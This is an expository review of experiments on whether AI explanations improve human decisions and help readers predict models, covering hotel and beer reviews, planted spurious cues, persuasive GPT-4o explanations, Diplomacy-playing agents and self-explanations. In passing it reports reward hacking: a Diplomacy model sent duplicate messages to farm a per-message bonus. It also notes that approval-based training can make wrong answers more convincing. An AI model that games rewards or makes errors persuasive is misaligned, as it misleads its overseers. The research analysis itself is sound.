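Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model was much more accurate than the people it advised. On a question with two possible answers, a person's accuracy with a model's advice is:

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

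Here p is how often the model is right, r is how often the person accepts its advice when it is right, and w is how often they accept it when it is wrong. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. An explanation that raised both r and w by 10 percentage points would raise the accuracy of people with the model's help by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10, or 7.4 points, without helping them tell when the model is wrong. They would still be right less often than the model alone.

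Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the model answered about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and earned bonuses for high accuracy. On the reviews, they could not earn a bonus just by copying the model.

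The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer. Some versions also highlighted the evidence for the other answer, either always or only when the model was unsure. Automatic explanations of the LSAT answers were too poor to use, so one of the researchers wrote explanations based on a test preparation book. The researchers also made some of the review highlights by hand to see whether better explanations would help.

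People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation for the model's chosen answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. If a model is right 80% of the time, an 8-point rise in the acceptance of wrong advice offsets a 2-point rise in the acceptance of right advice.

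The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think that participants who noticed a few of them learned to rely on the model less. If so, the improvement came from seeing the model fail, not from anything in the highlights.

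More participants found the explanations useful when a person had chosen the highlights (53% versus 38% on the beer reviews), but their accuracy was no better. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing". They also warn that tests in which people guess a model's output can be misleading about how much an explanation will improve decisions.

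### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Bansal's participants could judge each answer against their own reading of the review. A developer checking a new model may have to notice that it relies on the wrong evidence, without knowing beforehand what that evidence might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with such faults on purpose. They added a cue to every training image of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. A model can learn to use the tag even though it has nothing to do with a child's age. For other models, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

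To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10% of the images into any class.

They first compared explanations without involving users. Attribution maps usually marked the hospital tag when it was in the image. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, it was 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also marked the tag for sound models that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61), so a user who saw a highlighted tag could not be sure the model was using it.

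Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
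|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV (a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "striped") had a median rating that amounted to rejecting the faulty model. Among people who weren't warned, those given an explanation rated the faulty model lower, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But explanations that showed influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

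TCAV requires the user to supply a concept and example images of it, so someone who has never thought of hospital tags will not test for them. The researchers also tried using automatically generated image segments as concepts, but this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested. An interpretability agent might do better if it could think of many possible cues and test each one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explainer detect unknown cues, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains traces of a cue, a user still has to notice and understand them.

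### Explanations written to persuade

The explanations in these experiments were mostly highlights, maps and formulas, but language models can now write fluent arguments for any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of such arguments affects people's decisions. The study recruited 320 people, 40 for each combination of two tasks and four kinds of advice. One task was to judge from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other was to judge whether a secondary school student would pass a course.

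OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the explanations. One group saw only the prediction. For the other three, the researchers asked the model to answer first and then explain its answer plainly, "using a persuasive style", or "using a propaganda and logical fallacies style". They kept only cases where all three instructions produced the same prediction, so the quality of the advice was the same for every group.

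In one case, a 28-year-old executive worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. The plain explanation listed her occupation, degree and investments, and argued that executives often receive bonuses that make up for short hours. The propaganda version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and called her short hours a strategic choice.

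Each participant judged six practice cases and then 20 more. The explanation appeared word by word, as it would in a chatbot, and participants could answer only when it was complete. After answering, they rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of advice (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = .44). The study also found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

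Reliance, the share of cases in which people followed the AI, differed between conditions (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = .03) but did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. It was significantly higher with plain explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and reliance seemed to drop back with the propaganda version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Plain explanations therefore increased reliance the most, and a filter for exaggerated language would not have caught them.

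Marusich and colleagues then looked at why greater reliance had not improved accuracy, even though GPT-4o was right in about 70% of cases. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. With explanations, reliance rose as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, and in some conditions more, which may be why accuracy did not improve.

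Two other results point the same way. People took longer to answer after reading the propaganda version, even though timing started only when the text was complete. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when they read persuasive explanations (18 of 80 with the mild version and 19 of 80 with propaganda) than when they saw only the prediction (24 of 80) or read plain explanations (25 of 80), though this difference was not significant. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, so the loss of discernment needs to be tested again before it can be considered established. The lack of any clear gain in accuracy is better supported and agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found.

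### Empty explanations and unused ones

GPT-4o's explanations mostly repeated facts that participants could already read in the adjacent table. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell whether an explanation adds no information or adds information that people don't use.

Their method starts with a decision that has a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and a rule for scoring it. It then imagines an ideal user, who knows how often every piece of evidence goes with each answer and always makes the best choice. Write R(evidence) for this user's average score when they have a given piece of evidence. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

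- The *theoretical value* is R(input) − R(nothing). It is the most that anyone could gain from examining each case instead of always giving the best single answer.
- The *human-complementary value* is R(input) − R(people's unaided decisions). It is the part of the available information that people's own judgements do not already contain.
- The *behavioural value* is real people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

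The behavioural value is the kind of gain that ordinary experiments measure. The other two show how much gain was possible.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and output cannot help an ideal user who already has both, because it adds no information about the right answer. Such an explanation can help real people only because they overlook things or reason imperfectly. The proof does not cover explanations that draw on something the user cannot see. For instance, if the user is trying to tell which of two models produced a text, a report on the model's internal activity may contain evidence that is not in the text.

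To measure what an explanation could add for people, the researchers compare R(people's decisions and the explanation) with R(people's decisions). Suppose half of the reviews are fake, and people correctly tell real from fake 60% of the time. If the ideal user scores 60% from people's decisions alone and still scores 60% with the explanation added, the explanation adds nothing for this task. If the score rises to 75%, the explanation contains something people did not know. If people's own accuracy nevertheless stays at 60% when they see the explanation, they are not using that information.

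By this measure, most of Bansal's explanations of book and beer reviews added almost nothing. They contained some information about the right answer, but people had already got almost all of it from the review. Only the highlights for the chosen answer on book reviews added anything. The behavioural values ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that this analysis would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the full experiment, since it needs only people's unaided decisions.

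In the study of fake hotel reviews, by contrast, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar example reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But highlighting words at random also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the model, so some of the benefit may have come from people trusting its advice more or reading the review more carefully. The behavioural value cannot distinguish these effects from understanding, so an experimenter who wants to isolate what people learned from the explanation should give the comparison group a sham explanation.

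In a small audit, Guo and colleagues found a case where a simulated reader failed to use information in an explanation. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and asked which had produced a given text. The explanation consisted of short descriptions of the most important SAE features. Three features gave an ideal user nearly all the available information, but the simulated reader, the language model Qwen3-14B, gained only 2 points from three features and 4 points from five. A better explainer could have added little information, so the remedy would be a clearer presentation or a better-trained reader. People might use the descriptions differently from Qwen.

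The ideal user's score is an estimate. Every review is unique, so an ideal user who could look up each one in the data would seem to be right every time. To prevent this, the researchers group similar reviews and similar explanations, and check that the scores are similar on data they set aside. If the groups are too broad, they leave out details that a person could have used, and a useful explanation may seem uninformative.

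### What a reward for corrections would need

A prediction-based reward pays the agent in full when a reader foresees that the model will price a one-bedroom apartment at $1.5 million, even if the reader then accepts that price. A reward for corrections would pay only if the reader rejected it. It could also be designed to give no credit for blanket trust. If the model is wrong on exactly half of the test items, the formula for accuracy becomes:

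accuracy = ½ + ½ × (r − w)

The score rises only when the gap between r and w widens, so an explanation earns nothing extra if it makes readers accept right and wrong answers equally often or distrust everything. This matters because training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, and a reward for agreement or satisfaction would encourage that.

A reward for helping people catch and correct mistakes depends on knowing which of the model's outputs are wrong. Labelled data can supply ordinary errors, and researchers can plant hidden faults, as with Adebayo's hospital tags. Guo and colleagues describe model auditing in this way, with a researcher scoring a point for naming the actual bias in the training data. But an agent trained on planted faults might learn to find only faults of that kind. Labels are also scarcest on the questions where people most need help, because nobody is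 sure of the answer.

How much the readers already know also matters. An explanation can't help readers who can already spot every mistake. When readers know nothing about the subject, the agent can earn the reward most easily by working out the right answer and telling them, without explaining the model at all. Predictions are much easier to score, because they can be checked by running the model.

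## A human test of automatically generated hypotheses about Diplomacy-playing agents

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested an automated pipeline's explanations of a model's behaviour. They scored the explanations using expert ratings, language-model readers and human readers. The scores disagreed, so it would matter which one was used as a reward. The pipeline followed fixed steps and did not design its own experiments, so it was not quite an interpretability agent, but such an agent could produce the same kind of hypotheses.

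### Two ways of finding hypotheses

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate and then move their armies at the same time. In the "full-press" version, they can send each other any message they like, so they can form alliances and betray them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play this version. Yan and colleagues studied a model as it was trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The model played France, sent messages, kept a diary and submitted its orders through software tools.

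The researchers had 1,800 game transcripts from two training runs, one that kept improving and one that stalled. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which in total was too much text to read in full. They wanted to know how the model's play changed during training, and looked for answers in two ways.

One method used SAE features. The researchers passed the transcripts through a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which of about 262,000 features were active on each token. The features therefore describe what the Diplomacy model wrote, not its internal activity. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had shown that a single "reader" model can label text from any source in this way. Yan and colleagues selected features that became more or less active over training, then had a language model label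 them and combine related ones into *grouped features*, which the paper calls meta-features. One group combined four features related to Napoleon, because the model playing France had begun to write like an emperor.

In the other method, a language model summarised every game, then every batch of 36 games, and proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries only. These hypotheses were mostly about strategy over a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany, while the SAE features corresponded to habits that show up in a sentence or two, such as issuing ultimatums. Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared the writing of several language models.

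### Experts rated the summaries highest

Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses: 14 from summaries, 20 from grouped features and 20 from single features. Each hypothesis came with an explanation and three examples, and the raters did not know which method had produced it. For each one, they answered yes or no on whether it was helpful for understanding how the model changed and whether its meaning was clear. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, had also asked researchers to rate hypotheses on these two qualities.

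The developers found 90% of the summary hypotheses helpful, compared with 85% of the grouped features and 63% of the single features. Clarity ratings followed the same order (86%, 83% and 72%). Summaries got about 38 positive ratings for helpfulness out of 42 and grouped features got about 51 out of 60, so the gap between them is too small to mean much.

Raters judged helpfulness partly by whether they would want to explore the hypothesis further. That is reasonable to ask a developer who can go back to the full transcripts, but it does not test whether the hypothesis is true or whether anyone can use it. The instructions' example of a helpful hypothesis was that the agent increasingly "uses strategic deception to mislead opponents". A very similar hypothesis lowered people's accuracy by 23 points in the later test.

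### Model judges favoured the grouped features

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped three language models, acting as judges, distinguish text written early in training from text written late. The judges saw two 250-token excerpts, one from each stage, and had to tell them apart with and without the hypothesis. The judges are simulated readers, and their improvement with the hypothesis is an unusual kind of simulatability gain, because they predict when the model wrote a text instead of what it will write next.

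The hypothesis produced a statistically significant gain for 90% of grouped features, 45% of single features and only 21% of summaries, the type the experts had favoured.

The judges also agreed with one another much more when they had a hypothesis. Their agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses carry real information, but agreement alone doesn't establish that, since three judges who follow the same bad hint will also agree. Better evidence is that all three gave the same answer 71% of the time, and when they did, they were right in 97% of cases.

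The choice of excerpts could have inflated the gains. For a hypothesis that royal titles become more common, the researchers chose a late excerpt in which the relevant feature was strongly active and an early excerpt at random. The hint would point to the late excerpt even if royal titles had been just as common early on. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average gain from SAE features fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points, so this selection seems to explain little of the gain.

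In the same check, summaries gave an average gain of 8.3 points under both sampling methods, slightly more than the features, although they did far worse when the researchers counted significant results. A reward would normally depend on the size of the gain, so it might not have favoured the grouped features as strongly as the 90% figure suggests.

### Some hypotheses misled people

Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, of which six came from summaries, twelve from grouped features, and none from single features. Each volunteer saw up to five pairs of short excerpts and said which excerpt in each pair came from later in training. They then saw the same pairs again, each with a hypothesis. Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

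The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people had the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis: as training goes on, the model... | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| makes more territorial claims ("my territory") | Grouped feature | +52 |
| focuses more on attacking Germany | Summary | +41 |
| talks more like an emperor | Grouped feature | +35 |
| issues more ultimatums | Grouped feature | +32 |
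| builds more coalitions against shared enemies | Grouped feature | +27 |
| analyses other players' incentives more | Grouped feature | +23 |
| asserts its military strength more | Grouped feature | +15 |
| reflects more on its own manipulation | Grouped feature | +12 |
| offers more explicit exchanges | Grouped feature | −2 |
| proposes more formal non-aggression pacts | Grouped feature | −15 |
| takes a more aggressive tone | Summary | −15 |
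| produces more corrupted text | Grouped feature | −19 |
| makes fewer tool errors | Grouped feature | −23 |
| uses messages to deceive more often | Summary | −23 |
| takes more risks | Summary | −26 |
| suffers fewer early eliminations | Summary | −28 |
| uses more foreign languages | Grouped feature | −28 |
| struggles less with the tool for submitting orders | Summary | −48 |

Seven of the twelve grouped features raised accuracy, but only one of the six summaries did. With every hypothesis weighted equally, grouped features raised accuracy by an average of 9 points and summaries lowered it by about 17, so the average change across all 18 was close to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that even hypotheses that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless to humans".

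If people had ignored a hypothesis, their accuracy would have been about 50%. Where accuracy fell well below that, people were probably using the hypothesis but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. All three hypotheses about something becoming *less* common lowered accuracy. To use one, a reader has to infer that the excerpt with more errors is the earlier one, then choose the other. Some people may have got this the wrong way round, but the study did not test this, and three hypotheses are too few to establish a pattern.

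Yan and colleagues offer other explanations. Several pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language, so people could not find what the hint described. Other features were too subtle to spot in a ten-minute survey. Summaries describe behaviour that may be visible only over a longer stretch of play. For example, a short excerpt cannot show that the model is surviving for longer. But the language models also read short excerpts, so excerpt length alone does not explain why grouped features did so much better with the models than with people.

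### What about eight answers per hypothesis can show

The 277 answers cover 18 hypotheses, each tested with and without the hint, which leaves about eight answers for each combination. On eight questions, someone guessing at random would score 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, more than a quarter of the time. Accuracy with the hypothesis about deception was 25%, or about two right answers in eight, and someone guessing would do at least that badly about one time in seven.

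Yan and colleagues planned to compare people's answers with McNemar's test, which counts only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The exact version of the test requires at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the usual threshold for significance. With eight answers, only hypotheses with the most extreme effects on people's answers could pass.

The results vary more than guessing would predict. If people were only guessing, the 18 scores, with eight answers each, would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, but the actual figure was about 29. Some hypotheses therefore probably helped or misled people on these excerpts, but the study doesn't reliably show which ones, except perhaps for a few at the top and bottom of the table.

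Each hypothesis was also tested on only five pairs of excerpts, and one odd pair could affect several people's answers. The paper describes the gain as a comparison on identical pairs, but each published gain equals accuracy with the hypothesis minus roughly 48%, which suggests that the researchers used one average baseline for all the hypotheses. If so, a hypothesis with unusually difficult pairs would look worse than it was.

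People always saw the pairs without a hypothesis first, as Hase and Bansal's students had. Practice might therefore have inflated the gains, though it can't explain the losses.

The comparison between types of hypothesis is also limited to 18 hypotheses about one game, so the apparent advantage of grouped features over summaries might not appear in another environment or with a different selection. Some of the disagreement between ratings and performance may arise because the experts knew the training environment well, while the volunteers had only a few minutes with it.

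### How each score would rank the explanations

The experts' ratings appear only as averages for each type, so the three evaluations can be compared by type but not hypothesis by hypothesis.

| Score | Summaries | Grouped features | Single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: rated helpful | 90% | 85% | 63% |
| Model judges: significant gain | 21% | 90% | 45% |
| People: raised accuracy | 1 of 6 | 7 of 12 | Not tested |
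| People: average change | −17 points | +9 points | Not tested |

A reward based on expert ratings would have ranked summaries first, just ahead of grouped features, and would have taught an agent to propose broad claims about strategy that sound worth investigating. A reward for passing the model judges' significance test would have ranked grouped features first by a wide margin and summaries last.

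A reward based on people's accuracy would also have favoured grouped features on average, but rewards would have varied widely within each type. The hypothesis about Germany came from a summary and ranked second of the 18, while five grouped features would have earned a negative reward. Model judges and people agreed on which type was better, but it would have been hard to tell from the judges' high pass rate that so many grouped features would mislead people. A model can be a better substitute for people on a narrower task. In *RouterInterp* (2026), a language model and people labelled the same 150 examples, and the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

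Parkhamchuk and Payne's interpretability agent wrote descriptions of SAE features and tried to raise their score, which depended on how well a language model could use each description to predict which sentences would activate the feature. As they revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions came to resemble those of Delphi, an existing labelling program, because descriptions in that style scored higher. In one run, the agent rephrased its description 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%, without investigating the feature any further.

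Human experts' descriptions scored 58% on this test, compared with 81% for the agent's and 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, an expert wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That description scored 59%, while Delphi's simpler one, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were more accurate but that the qualifying details confused the scorer. People might also have found the longer descriptions hard to use. The comparison covered only 27 features.

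Yan and colleagues also tested the hypotheses as advice to a player. They added ten of the behaviours, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model playing France, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The ten included formal pacts and risk-taking, which had lowered people's accuracy in the survey. The two results are compatible because advice can improve play without helping anyone recognise a late excerpt.

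However, the evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks. The paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, but its reported p-value of .006 matches twenty of each. With ten of each, the same averages and standard deviations give a p-value just above .05. The comparison games also had no extra advice, so other examples of Diplomacy messages might have helped as much.

A reward based on short excerpts would also miss some of the behaviour that developers most need to know about. The Diplomacy model received a small bonus for each message it sent, and it learned to send duplicates. It later wrote duplicate diary entries too, although these brought no bonus. Readers can recognise imperial titles at once, but they can't recognise a duplicate from an excerpt that contains only one of the copies. Unless readers could also search whole games, an agent trained on such excerpts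 would therefore be rewarded more for reporting the titles than for reporting the reward hacking.

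## Whether language models' explanations of themselves help readers predict them

The hypotheses about the Diplomacy model came from a separate pipeline, but users can also ask a language model to explain its own answers. These *self-explanations* cost almost nothing and are the kind most people see. To be worth its expense, an interpretability agent would have to help people predict the model better than self-explanations do.

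A model may not know why it gave an answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* tested this by asking models to edit a text so that their verdict on it would change, then showing them the edited text in a new conversation. For example, if a model says it would have accepted a job applicant who had a computer science degree, it should accept the CV once that degree is added. The largest Llama 2 model's edits worked for film reviews but not for three other tasks. This method checks whether a model's explanation matches its own behavior, while a predictive-utility test also checks whether a reader can apply the explanation to a new case.

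### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a sensible explanation that misleads its reader. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

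They score explanations with two measures. *Simulation precision* is how often the reader's inferences are right:

precision = inferences that match the model's answer ÷ questions for which the reader can infer an answer

*Simulation generality* is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose an explanation lets the reader infer an answer to six of ten edited questions. If the model gives the expected answer to five of the six, precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.4, generality is 0.6. Generality is needed because an explanation could be very precise but cover only a handful of nearly identical questions. For example, the explanation "Humans do not eat meat" would apply to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

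Chen and colleagues took their questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote ten edited questions for each explanation, and three Mechanical Turk workers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Workers had to accept the claims in the explanation even when they were false. For example, if an explanation included the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, workers were supposed to infer that the model would answer yes when asked whether pigs can.

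The workers did not always agree on what an explanation implied. One model's explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the edited question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some workers thought the explanation showed how the model would decide, and others thought it didn't help because it didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. Reasoning written before the answer (a *chain of thought*) and justifications written afterwards (*post-hoc* explanations) did not clearly differ in precision. When the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can at least detect very bad explanations.

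The experiment shows how often explanations mislead people who rely on them, but not whether those people would predict better without them, because nobody made predictions without an explanation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on yes/no questions, and a reader who saw only the model's first answer might do better than that.

### Plausible explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on whether it was factually correct and coherent. They collected four explanations for each question, two from each model, and checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.012, practically zero, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388.

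Chen and colleagues infer that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise, but they did not train a model to test this. They argue that noisy ratings can't explain the lack of correlation between ratings and precision, since raters agreed with one another far more than their ratings agreed with precision. However, readers could infer an answer to only about 59% of the edited questions, so each explanation's precision was measured on about six questions, and one unexpected answer would change it by 17 percentage points. That much noise in the precision scores could hide a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

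### People gained confidence but little accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline. They also used StrategyQA, and compared seven ways of editing its questions. Three language models each wrote one set of edits. The other four sets followed fixed rules, such as changing "all" to "some" or replacing a key term.

In the first phase, readers saw a question, the model's answer and an edited version of the question, and predicted the model's answer to the edited version. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation and predicted again. The human study used 50 questions with seven edits each, and GPT-4 answered them all. The readers were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The table shows their accuracy, based on 100 predictions per row in each phase.

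| Type of edit | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context added | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Quantity changed | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
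| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

With explanations, volunteers' overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The paper doesn't report a significance test. If 60 or more predictions switched between right and wrong, a net gain of 15 could plausibly be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, because volunteers saw each item first without its explanation.

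Readers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A reward based on how well readers felt they understood the model would have scored these explanations highly.

The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations helped and when they did not. One explanation mentioned that a US programme gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's view on whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation depended on several conditions, and the edited question changed one of them, so the volunteer could not tell whether the model would give the same answer. A third explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

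### Why simulated readers seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two simulated readers, with explanations from three target models. The weaker reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to choose yes or no, but the simulated readers could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. The weaker reader's results for GPT-4's chain of thought, on edits written by GPT-3.5, show the effect:

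| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 44.2% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 35.8% | 65.9% |

The reported gain is 30.1 points, but accuracy on answered questions rose by less than 5 points. If the reader had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 77%, a gain of less than 14 points. Most of the reported gain therefore came from the reader answering more questions. A few other rows in the paper's results show more correct answers than answered questions, which is impossible under its definitions, so the average gains are approximate.

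Stronger readers gain less from explanations partly because they predict better without them. When an edit added context to the question, GPT-4.1 predicted 63% of answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 could often work out the target model's answer from its own knowledge, so it had less to learn from the explanation. A reward based on this gain could be twice as large for the same explanation with a weak reader as with a strong one.

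### Eighteen models explaining their predictions

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 18 target models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In six datasets, the models made yes/no predictions about people described in real or synthetic records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. In a seventh, they chose between two outcomes of a self-driving car crash. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of questions. For each pair, five simulated readers saw the target model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without the model's explanation.

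For the six datasets of records, the second question used another record from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues objected to artificial edits because changing one feature at a time can create impossible cases. One edit produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Real records avoid this problem. They can also differ in two features, which tests whether the explanation covers how those features interact.

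The researchers also normalised each gain by dividing it by the largest gain possible. For GPT-5.2, readers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7%. This means the explanations removed about a third of the readers' errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused.

Each of the 18 models' explanations improved predictions on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% when normalised. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. The normalised gain also varied widely by dataset, from 6% on the car crashes to 43% on diabetes. On the crashes, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

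The explanations helped the weaker reader more, even after normalising for how much room each reader had to improve. Across all target models, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the readers. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, readers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer seem well founded. If readers had known in advance how often the model changes its answer, the comparison could have shown what else they learned from the explanations.

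The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of models. Explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the lowest normalised gain in the main test. This model gives almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer helps a reader a lot in predicting the others. When Mayne and colleagues compared readers who had seen the first question, answer and explanation with readers who had seen none of them, the smallest model had the highest gain in its family. Most of that gain came from seeing the answer, so using this baseline would wrongly attribute it to the explanation.

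### How much comes from self-knowledge

Another model's explanation might help readers just as much as a model's own, if it makes sensible points about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

In one case, a woman in an entry-level sales job had a bachelor's degree, a low salary and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly her short time at the company, while Sonnet's was low pay in a junior role for someone of her age and education. In the second record, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's second answer correctly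 from that model's explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

Such clear differences were not typical. Self-explanations were more useful in all five families, even when the other explanation came from a stronger model, but the advantage was small:

| Target models | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
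| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

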